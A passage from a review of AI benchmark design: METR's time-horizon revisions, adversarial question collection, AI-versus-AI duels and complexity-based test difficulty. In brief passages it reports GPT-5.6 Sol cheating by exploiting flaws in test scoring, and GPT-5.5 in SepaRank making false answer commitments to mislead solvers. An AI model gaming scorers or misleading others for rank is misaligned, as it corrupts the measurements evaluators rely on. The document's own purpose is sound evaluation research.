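| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

The seven models stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them changed. Opus 4.5's horizon went from 54 to 91 times as long as the first GPT-4's. METR says the new estimates generally fell within the old error ranges. That is true of six of these seven models, but the new estimate for the November 2023 GPT-4 fell below its old range, which started at 4.0 minutes.

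The trend became steeper because estimates for older systems fell and those for newer ones rose. Since 2023, the longest time horizon doubled every 165 days under version 1.0 and every 131 days under version 1.1. The new figure is just inside the old 95% range of 129 to 211 days. But METR notes that this range allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two versions share most of their tasks, so the shift is larger than it looks. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the three earliest systems in that trend kept their old estimates.

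METR had also switched to different software for running the tests, and it checked how much this mattered by running some systems in both set-ups. For o3, results exist for all four combinations:

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 min | 78 min |
| New tasks | 116 min | 119 min |

Changing the tasks lengthened o3's horizon by 22 minutes with the old software and by 41 with the new. Changing the software shortened it by 16 minutes on the old tasks and lengthened it by 3 on the new ones. This supports METR's view that the tasks caused most of the shift. But for GPT-4o, whose horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to about 5, the tasks and the software seem to have contributed equally.

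This resembles a small NAEP bridge study. METR concludes that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that version 1.1 therefore measures a slightly different quantity. METR had no strict rule for choosing tasks. It placed each new task on the scale by timing people on it, but this couldn't ensure that the new eight-hour tasks were as hard for AI as the old ones.

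The extension made the measurements more precise. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the range fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But people had timed only 5 of the 31 long tasks, compared with 6 of 14 in version 1.0. The lengths of all the others were estimates.

### Past sixteen hours

Version 1.1 began to run out almost at once. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called it nearly saturated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizons in METR's data file as of October:

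| System | 50% horizon (95% range) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h |

The ranges for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview overlap almost completely. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally, writing in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that it was "really hard to discriminate between different capability levels" in this range. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it reported "at least 16 hours" and noted on the page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, and none takes more than 30 hours. Although a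 time horizon has no maximum in principle, METR has no results to fit the curve to beyond its longest tasks.

With so few long tasks, a handful of disputed successes can decide the result. In June METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks by exploiting flaws in how the tests scored them. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. In a May review of other systems, METR had judged that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

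METR published its second extension on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), it adds tasks with much longer estimated times and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is two and a half times the horizon at which METR had stopped trusting the old suite, and it matches the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026.

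The new suite also tests judgement. METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results help show what AI still cannot do, but they are hard to express in hours. A person might need a day to design an evaluation, but a system could fail at it for reasons that have little to do with how long the work takes.

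### What the curve and the stopwatch contribute

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected an error in how it fitted its curves. The program had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow. A strong system solves most of the suite, so a shallower curve through its results falls to 50% at a longer task length, which overstates the system's horizon. The correction lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR's initial estimate for Opus 4.6, about 14.5 hours, fell to 12.

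Later that month METR published an analysis of how much other reasonable choices would matter. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive system because it was closest to the end of the suite:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use other plausible curves | up to 35% lower |
| Use only private tasks | 40% lower, at 7 h 11 min |
| Treat every task over eight hours as eight hours | 10–15% lower |
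| Adjust for noise in the human times | about 36% lower, but very uncertain |

Using only private tasks and also adjusting for noise gives 5 hours 20 minutes, at the bottom of the published range. The private-task figure is lower mainly because it excludes a few tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four of them, going from 0% to 100% on one. All of RE-Bench is public, but Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

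METR also found a case in which better performance produces a shorter horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very short tasks, and the logistic curve can fit such failures only by becoming shallow. When METR changed all of the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Fixing only these careless mistakes would therefore lower the model's position on METR's main chart.

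Giving all systems the same slope would limit this effect, and METR found that doing so predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any alternative it tried. A shared slope would also rank systems in the same order at every success rate. With separate slopes, Opus 4.6 has a longer 50% horizon than Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon.

The human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest times are likely to be overestimates, because a task is more likely to appear among the longest if its time was overestimated. This inflates the best systems' horizons.

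Another bias works in the opposite direction. METR averages only successful attempts, so people who gave up after ten hours do not count towards a task's length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10% in this analysis.

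The trend is steadier because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount cancels out, though an error that grows with task length would not. If METR's strongest programmers tended to take the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the trend would look slower. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data. So far, the choice of tasks has mattered more than the timing, since the change from version 1.0 to 1.1 shortened the doubling time by a fifth.

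### Clean tasks and ordinary work

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they need little background knowledge. METR rated the tasks on 16 features that make real work messy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an average score of 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8.

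METR concedes most of this criticism. Its two-hour tasks are ones that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would be faster. It found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic checks scored it. METR also found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting levels, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

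Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the chart with what developers report about their own work. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for internal tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies' tasks are messier, and the extrapolation may also be wrong. METR expects differences of that size, but they count against forecasts that treat a horizon on clean software tasks as a horizon for research in general. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than such forecasts predicted. This is stronger evidence against them, because a constant gap between clean and messy work would not explain the slower growth.

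### Whether a very long task is one task

A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that a supposed 16-hour task is basically two eight-hour tasks joined together. The commenter also describes the suite as three benchmarks in one: very short tasks that GPT-4 had saturated, a middle group that GPT-5 had saturated, and RE-Bench, where progress continued. Opus 4.6's horizon drops when the public tasks are excluded, which fits this description of the suite's top end.

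METR's definition excludes tasks that are easy to split, so the suite should not contain long tasks made by joining independent shorter ones. The results cannot yet show whether the definition works. If a 24-hour task were really two independent 12-hour tasks, each of which Opus 4.6 completes half the time, it would complete both 25% of the time, while its fitted curve predicts about 40% for a 24-hour task. But the suite has so few tasks of this length that the curve there is mostly extrapolation, and a system that can do one half of a job may be more likely than usual to do the other.

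A reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* raises a harder problem: most tasks of 16 hours or more are not self-contained. People who work on something for weeks talk to colleagues, wait for results and change their goals. A test designer can remove all of this to make the task easy to score, but then the task is less like the long work the horizon is supposed to represent.

### The price of another doubling

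Timing someone on a task means paying them for at least as long as the task takes. If horizons double every 131 days, collecting the same number of timed attempts at the frontier each year takes about seven times as many hours as the year before. If they double every 3.6 months, it takes ten times as many. The estimate of more than a million dollars for timing 50 tasks of 32 hours each would soon be out of date, because frontier tasks would be longer.

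Eventually people would also be too slow to measure how long tasks take. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would grow from a working week to a working year in about 20 months. If someone then started a year-long task to measure its length, the best horizon would have grown tenfold by the time they finished. A task that no one has completed also has no measured length.

Evaluators can estimate how long a task takes people instead of timing them, as METR already does for most of its long tasks, but the errors are larger. *BRIDGE* (2026) instead predicts human times from the results of AI systems, after calibrating those results against known human times. This could make it much cheaper to place existing benchmarks on the scale. It helps little at the top of the scale, because when every system fails a task, evaluators learn only that the task is hard.

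The reply in the "bigger boat" discussion lists other options, such as training AI judges to rate difficulty or using records of ordinary work, and suggests that the original time horizon may eventually not be worth maintaining. Many of the replacements would not use human hours. To connect such a measure to the record it has built since 2025, METR would have to run the same systems on both the old and new measures while those systems are still available.

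## Experiments with questions aimed at current systems

Timing people on METR's tasks gets more expensive as AI improves. A cheaper way to keep a test hard is to look for questions that current systems get wrong. At first people searched for these questions, and more recently AI systems have written them for each other. Such a test can keep growing as long as the best systems make mistakes. But its scores are hard to compare over time, because each batch of questions depends on which systems the writers were trying to defeat.

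### People who try to fool a system

*Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a test that researchers built in rounds. NLI, or natural language inference, is the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. A paid worker sees a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and writes a statement that fits the label but that a target system will misjudge. After each round, the researchers reserve a new test set, train a stronger target system on the collected examples, and start again.

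The project ran for three rounds. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) report in *Dynabench* that systems with over 90% accuracy on two older tests of the same task could not exceed 50% on the second and third rounds, where guessing gives about 33%. Fooling the target system also became harder, and in the later rounds fewer than one attempt in ten produced a confirmed error.

Dynabench turned the procedure into a public website. It started with four tasks: language inference, answering questions about a passage, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech. Kiela and colleagues proposed measuring a system by its error rate against people trying to fool it. This metric needs no fixed list of items, but it depends on who those people are. Kiela and colleagues expected trained linguists to fool systems far more often than paid crowd workers, so a 10% error rate would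 mean different things against the two groups.

Both projects lost some of their original purpose. Adversarial NLI became an ordinary fixed benchmark. GPT-3 scored barely above chance on it in 2020, and by 2023 Google's PaLM 2 answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly. Dynabench began collecting a fourth round of language inference questions when it launched in 2020, and later moved from Facebook to MLCommons, an industry consortium.

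### Twenty rounds in three versions

Three rounds are too few to show where such a process leads. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, therefore ran 20 daily rounds using only ten passages. One group of workers wrote statements without trying to fool a model, a second tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements, and other workers checked the labels.

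The researchers then trained a system on each collection and tested all three on about 1,000 statements that experts had written without a target. The system trained on ordinary statements did best for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the system trained on statements aimed at the updated target made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements.

The target that never changed is the most useful part of the design for measurement. Workers fooled it at a roughly constant rate throughout, so they were not getting much better or worse at writing questions. They fooled the updated target less and less often, and the researchers could attribute that decline to changes in the target. A benchmark that keeps recruiting new question writers could also keep one old system as a target to check whether the writers' skill is changing, at least until they fool it almost every time.

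### The bias against the target

Suppose systems A and B each fail 20% of a pool of candidate questions, and B fails half of the questions that A fails. On a test made only of the questions A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although the two are equally good. A newer system that played no part in the selection has the same advantage as B, so the first jump in scores after such a test's release overstates progress.

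Humanity's Last Exam is biased against the AI systems of its time. According to the University of Sydney (2026), its makers rejected every question that an AI could then answer. GPT-4o initially scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%, which shows that the questions were hard for the systems of early 2025, as they had been selected to be.

Questions also become easier for AI over time. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) measures this with the logistic curve. It subtracts a typical system's chance of answering a question correctly from a skilled person's chance, and it also accounts for disagreement among experts about the answer, since an ambiguous question can look adversarial. If a question has a difficulty of 1.5 and a slope of 1, a person with an ability of 2 has a 62% chance of answering it correctly. A system with an ability of 1 has a 38% chance, so the margin is 24 points.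 A later system with an ability of 3 has an 82% chance, which makes the margin −20 points. Evaluators could recalculate these margins each year to find out which questions are still harder for AI than for skilled people, as their writers intended.

### A theory of the loop

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, studied whether repeatedly collecting cases and training a system on them is guaranteed to make it more accurate on all the cases that matter. Their theorems do not directly address whether scores stay comparable.

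The theory generously assumes that developers can always train a classifier (a system that sorts cases into two classes) with an error rate of at most ε on the current dataset, and that annotators can always find a representative sample of the cases it gets wrong. Each new dataset mixes the original data and the errors of each earlier classifier in equal parts. At the end, each case is decided by a majority vote of all the classifiers.

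If developers could train perfectly, so that ε was zero, no classifier would repeat an earlier one's mistake, and a vote of three would always be right. With a small ε, three rounds reduce the error to the order of ε². Assume that the original data represent all cases well:

1. The first classifier fails on at most ε of all cases.
2. The second dataset gives half its weight to the original data and half to the first classifier's errors. The second classifier can therefore fail on at most 2ε of each half.
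3. The third dataset has three equal parts, so the third classifier can fail on at most 3ε of each.

The vote goes wrong only if at least two classifiers fail on the same case. The chance of this is at most ε × 2ε for the first and second classifiers, ε × 3ε for the first and third, and 2ε × 3ε for the second and third, for a total of 11ε². With an ε of 2%, the error falls to 0.44% or less. If ε is above about 9%, the guarantee is worthless because 11ε² is larger than ε.

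More rounds may bring no further gain. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds, the classifiers can follow all the rules and still leave an error of at least ε²/8. In their proof, the classifiers share a small blind spot that never becomes important enough to fix.

For example, let ε be 2% and let every classifier fail on 1% of all cases. One-hundredth of these failures, or 0.01% of all cases, are the same for every classifier, and the rest are new each time. The shared failures make up only 1% of the errors that annotators collect from a classifier, so the next classifier can repeat them and stay within the permitted 2%. Since every classifier fails on these cases, the vote does too. The classifiers run out of new cases to fail on after about 2/ε rounds, or 100 in this example, but the theorem also covers longer loops.

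This is a worst case, so the researchers simulated the loop on a set of small photographs and a set of language inference questions. They first removed every case that a reference system got wrong, so that a perfect score was possible. The error still levelled off above zero in 100 runs with photographs and 50 with text. Runs that resembled the proof's construction early on tended to end with larger errors, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.68. The networks were tiny, with 40,000 and 120,000 adjustable numbers, so the simulations don't show when a modern system would stall.

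The theorem shows that gains in later rounds are not guaranteed, but it does not rule them out. It is therefore consistent with the 20-round experiment, where collecting against a target helped only after the fourth round. The setups also differ, since Wallace and colleagues trained a single system on all the data instead of taking a vote, and they compared their approach with ordinary data collection.

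A layered design has a better guarantee. Annotators run three rounds, take the majority vote, and collect the errors of that vote. They use these errors to start another three rounds, and then do the same once more. A final vote combines the three earlier votes. After these nine rounds, the error is of order ε³. Shirali and colleagues prove that an error of ε³/2 can remain, so the second layer is not guaranteed to square the error again, as the first did, and bring it down to ε⁴. They also warn that the design would be hard to organise, and that more layers might be impractical.

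### Rising scores without progress

In the example of the proof's construction where ε is 2%, each classifier is right on 99% of the cases that the previous one got wrong. A chart of scores on the previous round's questions would therefore show a jump from 0% to 99% in every round, even though every classifier fails on 1% of all cases.

Annotators would also find new failures every time, so the test would never look saturated. Only a sample of ordinary cases, chosen without regard to any system's mistakes, would show that nothing had improved. Wallace and colleagues had such a sample in their expert test, and a growing battery built from systems' failures needs one too.

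Faulty labels make the problem worse. Suppose 5% of cases have random labels. A classifier gets half of those wrong and makes real mistakes on another 2% of all cases. More than half of its apparent errors then come from the random labels. If errors make up half of the next dataset, the share of randomly labelled cases rises from 5% to 30%. Shirali and colleagues prove that when the share of random labels is larger than ε, these cases can make up a substantial part of the dataset for many rounds.

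The same arithmetic applies to a test that nobody trains on. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 2% of candidate questions, and every system fails those:

| Share of sound questions the target fails | Share of its failures that are faulty questions |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 1% | 67% |

Checking therefore matters more as systems improve. In the 20-round experiment, at least three other workers labelled each statement, and the researchers dropped those with too much disagreement. The checks removed 30% of the ordinary statements and 37% of those aimed at the updated target. Some of the extra statements removed had probably fooled the target only because their labels were wrong or unclear.

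### Fresh questions of the old kind

Evaluators can avoid the bias against particular systems by writing new questions the same way as the old ones, without looking at which systems fail them. This can work well. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, scores fell but the systems ranked in almost the same order.

Recht and colleagues also found that a difference in photograph selection that few readers would notice had a large effect on scores. They asked people whether each photograph showed the object in its label, and recorded how often people agreed. When they matched the agreement rates of the original photographs, scores fell by about 12 points on average. When they chose the photographs with the highest agreement, scores rose by about 2 points. Both sets came from the same pool of candidates, so the difference in selection changed scores by about 14 points. The old and new scores were still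 comparable because dozens of systems were scored on both tests.

LiveBench regularly refreshes its questions, using recent material such as mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. Its developers planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month. If every system scored 12 points lower on the new questions than on the ones they replaced, overall scores would fall by about 2 points that month. That is more than the 1.1 points that separated the top five systems in late 2025, so comparing scores from different months could rank a weaker system above a stronger one.

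The questions that stay link each month's test to the next. After half a year, though, every question would have been replaced. Comparisons over longer periods would need either a chain of monthly links or the same systems tested on both the earlier and later questions. Constant replacement prevents memorised answers from accumulating, but it requires more linking work than a fixed test.

Fresh questions also have to be hard enough. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *MathDuels* that AI systems now do well even on newly released competition problems, such as those from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics contest. They doubt that releasing new problems of this kind each year can keep separating the best systems.

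### Mathematical duels between systems

In 1535 the Venetian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia and his rival Antonio Maria Fior each set the other 30 problems. Tartaglia solved all the problems he was given, and Fior solved none. Two research groups have adapted this contest for AI. The format is attractive for an open-ended battery because stronger systems should also write harder questions.

In MathDuels, each of 19 systems writes 30 problems and tries to solve the other systems' problems. An AI verifier removes badly posed problems and corrects wrong answers. Of the 570 problems, 559 remained, which gave 10,062 attempts. The researchers fit the logistic curve with equal slopes and fix the solving rating of one system, Grok 4.1 Fast, at 1500. A system's rating as an author is the average difficulty of its problems, and its overall rating is the average of its solving and author ratings.

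The best solver was not the best author:

| System | Solving | Writing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2214 | 1624 | 1919 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2268 | 1473 | 1870 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2047 | 1427 | 1737 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2043 | 1307 | 1675 |
| Grok 4.20 | 1950 | 1020 | 1485 |

Xu and colleagues found some evidence that newcomers make the test harder. Of the problems by the two newest systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, 27.6% defeated at least one of the three best earlier solvers. For problems by the other systems, the figure was 8.0%. (The paper counts 275 problems by the two newcomers, although each system wrote only 30 in the main experiment, so this comparison must use a larger collection.)

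Many of the problems were still too easy. About 39% were solved by every solver, and the logistic curve gives such problems no finite difficulty. The researchers add a penalty that keeps the estimates finite. The strength of this penalty therefore affects the average difficulty of an author's problems, and with it the writing rating and half of the overall rating.

GPT-5.4 came second in a contest in which it was also the verifier. When the researchers repeated the check with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two verifiers agreed on whether to keep a problem in 97.5% of cases. That is reassuring, but Gemini came first in the same contest, so neither verifier was independent. A verifier of this kind may also be wrong once the problems are too hard for every available system.

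Fixing one system's rating makes different runs easier to compare, as long as evaluators can still run that system. If a twentieth system joined, it would have to attempt the 570 existing problems, and the 19 earlier systems would each have to attempt its 30. These 1,140 attempts would provide plenty of data for comparing the new system with the earlier ones. The new problems could also change how the earlier systems rank against each other, as any new test can.

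### Puzzles that check themselves

*The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) avoids the need for a verifier by using puzzles in computer code. Each puzzle is a short program that returns true or false for a given input, and the opponent must find an input that makes it return true. The proposer must also provide a working solution. If that solution fails, the opponent gets a point. If it works and the opponent fails, the proposer gets the point. If both succeed, neither scores.

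Eighteen systems played 918 duels of 14 rounds each, at a cost of about $2,400. The researchers repeated the tournament three times, and the rankings correlated at 0.95. The ranking correlated at 0.69 with Humanity's Last Exam and at 0.84 with ARC-AGI-2. Opponents solved 56% of all proposed puzzles, and the proposer's own solution was wrong for another 28%, so only about one puzzle in six earned its proposer a point.

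The duel ratings mostly measure the ability to write puzzles, because the best systems solve nearly all the puzzles they are given. GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort solved 89% of valid puzzles, the fifth-best result, but finished fourteenth because fewer than 10% of its own puzzles earned a point. GPT-5.4 finished 300 rating points ahead of GPT-5.5, equivalent to winning about 85% of the time, yet GPT-5.5 scored higher on four of the five established benchmarks in the comparison. Henniger and Poesia treat the wide gap as evidence that duels still distinguish the top systems. It may instead reflect GPT-5.4's particular skill at writing puzzles, since 60% of its puzzles earned points, compared with 38% for GPT-5.5.

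A proposer can also win by building a puzzle around a secret, such as two large prime numbers. Multiplying them is easy, but an opponent who sees only the product will find it very hard to recover them. Other cryptographic operations work the same way. The strongest proposers in The Token Games tended to use this kind of puzzle. Cryptography was the most common topic in GPT-5.5's puzzles, and GPT-5.4 stood out for its use of hashing, which scrambles data in a way that is hard to reverse.

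To check for this, the researchers asked each proposer to solve its own puzzles again without its notes. Either the proposer or the opponent solved 95% of the valid puzzles, so most of them did not depend on a secret. The remaining 5% make up more than a fifth of the puzzles that earned a point and come mainly from the strongest proposers. Henniger and Poesia attribute these unsolved puzzles to real difficulty, but the experiment cannot distinguish a very hard puzzle from one that nobody can solve without the secret.

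### SepaRank: rewarding disagreement

*Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) introduces SepaRank, a game that uses no judge and is designed to remove the reward for secrets. A proposer asks a question with two possible answers and commits to one. Several solvers then each state a probability p that the proposer committed to the first answer.

Solvers pay a penalty called the Brier score, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the proposer committed to the first answer and 0 if it committed to the second. If y is 1, a solver that said 90% loses 0.01, one that said 50% loses 0.25, and one that said 10% loses 0.81. A solver that believes the probability is q has an expected loss of

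q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This is smallest when p equals q, so solvers do best by stating what they believe.

The proposer's reward grows with the spread of the solvers' probabilities, measured for example by their variance. If five solvers give 90%, 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%, the variance is 0.126. If they all give the same probability, it is zero. The question "Is the number I'm thinking of odd?" should therefore earn the proposer no reward, because sensible solvers will all give 50%. The same should hold for a question about the unknown prime factors of a huge number.

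This protection depends on solvers reporting low confidence when they can't work out the answer. GPT-4o mini was often confident and wrong, and its average loss of 0.388 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. A proposer could earn something from a secret if the panel included a solver like this.

Another weak point is a solver that closely resembles the proposer. Suppose this solver tends to "think of" the same number as the proposer and answers 100%, while four other solvers answer 50%. The variance is then 0.04 instead of zero. Developers often enter several versions of a system, so evaluators would need to check for this. In The Token Games, solvers were no better at puzzles from their own developer's systems, but those proposers were trying to defeat their opponents rather than divide a panel.

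### What SepaRank found

Han and colleagues tested 11 systems from five developers in two versions of the game. In one version, proposers wrote short programs that output 0 or 1, and in the other they asked ordinary questions. Each version had ten games of 20 rounds. In each round, every system proposed one question, and five of the others answered it. The researchers ran all systems at their lowest reasoning setting to save money.

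The results correlated at 0.94 with the systems' average on established benchmarks. With only 11 systems, the 95% range for this correlation runs from roughly 0.78 to 0.98. The systems also ranged from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5, and almost any reasonable test would put such different systems in a similar order. The correlation was 0.95 even with WinoGrande, which is too easy to separate the best systems well. Separating the best systems is more important for a growing test. GPT-5.5 clearly beat GPT-5.4 in the program version, but many systems ranked next to each other were indistinguishable in the version with ordinary questions.

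Another problem with the program version was that the committed answer counted as correct even if the program produced the other one. Proposers committed to the true output 87% of the time, but false commitments earned 2.4 times the reward of true ones. The false commitments may have separated solvers that worked out the program's output from those that answered as if the question were a trick.

GPT-5.5 came first and was the least honest proposer. It sometimes used the same kind of program twice, once with a true commitment and once with a false one. Claude Opus 4.8 committed honestly 97.5% of the time and explained most of its programs in comments, which made them easy to solve and lowered its rank. The ranking therefore rewards willingness to mislead as well as ability, and readers could easily confuse the two.

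Evaluators could remove this incentive from the program version by running each program and scoring solvers against its real output. They could not do the same for ordinary questions without a judge. In the version with ordinary questions and no judge, solvers sometimes predicted a proposer's habits instead of answering its question. One proposer kept asking whether the current year was 2025 and committing to "yes", so a solver learned to answer "yes" whatever the year. Han and colleagues count understanding other players as part of intelligence, but a score that rewards it measures something different from a test of mathematics or science.

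### When another system joins

SepaRank puts rewards and losses on a common footing by standardising them. In each round, it subtracts the average of the field from each system's result and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results vary. It does this separately for proposing and solving, then averages the two. The score therefore fails stability under new systems, as rescaled averages do. In the following example, A, B and C keep exactly the same results when D joins:

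| System | Proposer's reward | Solver's loss | Score before D joins | Score after D joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.24 | −1.30 | −1.27 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.17 | – | 0.83 |

D is an exceptional proposer, so it triples the standard deviation of the rewards. A's advantage over B in proposing now counts for a third as much, and B's advantage in solving counts for slightly more, so B overtakes A although neither has changed.

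In a real game, D would also answer questions, which would change the other systems' rewards. A question on which all the old solvers agree earns nothing, but it would earn something if D disagreed with them. Standardising also makes the systems' average score zero in every round, so the scores could not show progress over time. They could look the same even if every system became twice as capable in a year.

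The three designs differ in how they decide what is correct and how they turn the results into scores:

| | MathDuels | The Token Games | SepaRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 19 | 18 | 11 |
| Questions | 570 | 12,852 | 2,200 in each version |
| What decides the right answer | an AI verifier | the puzzle's code | the proposer's commitment |
| Scoring | logistic curve with one fixed system | Elo ratings from duels | results standardised across the field |

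Han and colleagues suggest a pairwise version for when the set of participants changes. Two proposers each put a question to the same group of solvers, and the proposer whose question produces the wider spread among the solvers wins. An Elo-style update then adjusts both proposers' ratings. A newcomer could join by playing a limited number of matches, so nobody would have to rerun the whole game. Each match would also compare two proposers directly, without standardising across all participants.

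The remedy would have the usual problems of rating pools, such as drift when players join and leave. Evaluators would also still have to choose the panel of solvers. If the panel keeps changing, proposers in 2028 will have to divide different solvers than in 2026, and wins in the two years may not be equally hard. If the panel stays the same for years, so does the task, but the best proposers may eventually divide the panel as widely as possible every time and become indistinguishable.

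Evaluators could change the panel gradually and have some proposers face both the old and new solvers, which would link the two panels just as shared systems link two tests. Han and colleagues also propose choosing stronger solvers more often as a game goes on, to encourage questions that separate the leaders. This would help with headroom but make the panel change faster.

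## Tests built without a fixed top: computed difficulty, human rarity and open problems

In duels and in SepaRank, the difficulty of a question depends on which systems take part. An evaluator could instead calculate how hard a question is before any system has attempted it. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has worked on this idea since the 1990s, using the mathematics of how much information it takes to describe something.

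### Difficulty in bits

The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. No general method can compute it, because nobody can tell in advance whether a short program that is still running will ever print the sequence and stop. Leonid Levin's variant, Kt, avoids this problem by also charging for running time:

Kt = the smallest possible value of (program length in bits + log₂ of running time in steps)

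A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps scores 20 + log₂(1,024) = 30 bits. This is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the work needed to find the program by trial and error. There are about a million 20-bit programs, and running each for 1,024 steps takes about a billion steps, or 2³⁰. Each extra bit doubles this work, and the scale has a true zero and no maximum.

In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used Kt to build the C-test, in which people or machines continue a sequence of letters. They set each item's difficulty by searching a very small programming language for the shortest program that generated the sequence. They also required every item to be "unquestionable", meaning that all the shortest explanations gave the same next letter. The series a, b, b, c, c fails because the next letter is c if the rule is to write the nth letter n times, but d if the rule is to write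 one a and then each later letter twice.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used the same mathematics in 2007 to define the universal intelligence of an agent, which is anything that acts and receives rewards:

universal intelligence = sum over all computable environments of 2^(−K) × expected reward

Here K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, and rewards are between 0 and 1. An environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. This definition covers every possible task, but it would be a poor metric for a growing set of tests. The weights add up to at most 1, so the score has a maximum, and each new complex environment would hardly change it. Hernández-Orallo also objects that simple, uninteresting environments dominate the sum. In the C-test, difficulty depends on the solution, so an item can count as hard even if its setting is easy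 to describe.

### A language model as the measuring instrument

The original C-test's programming language contained no knowledge of the world, so a list of English monarchs would have counted as almost random, although many people could continue it. In the new version, C-test ONE, programs are phrases in ordinary English, and a language model serves as the reference machine that runs them. The model's probabilities also determine each phrase's length in bits. If the model gives each word in a two-word phrase a probability of one in eight, the phrase's length is 3 + 3 = 6 bits. Running time is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model generates before it finishes.

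One item shows how this works. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which writes the items, proposed alternating between Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week:

1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday, …

Gemini first ran the rule several times from scratch to confirm that it always gave the same sequence. It then wrote shorter versions of the rule, as well as rival rules that fit the visible terms but continue differently. The main reference machine, a small open language model called Qwen3-14B, was used to calculate how many bits each one needed to encode. The shortest correct description needed 131.5 bits. For the item to pass, every rival had to need at least 20.6 bits more, which is the number of bits it takes to add an exception to a rule. With only five terms visible, the item failed because a rule that repeats those five terms forever needed just 138.9 bits. With 13 terms visible,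 the shortest rival needed 165 bits and the item passed.

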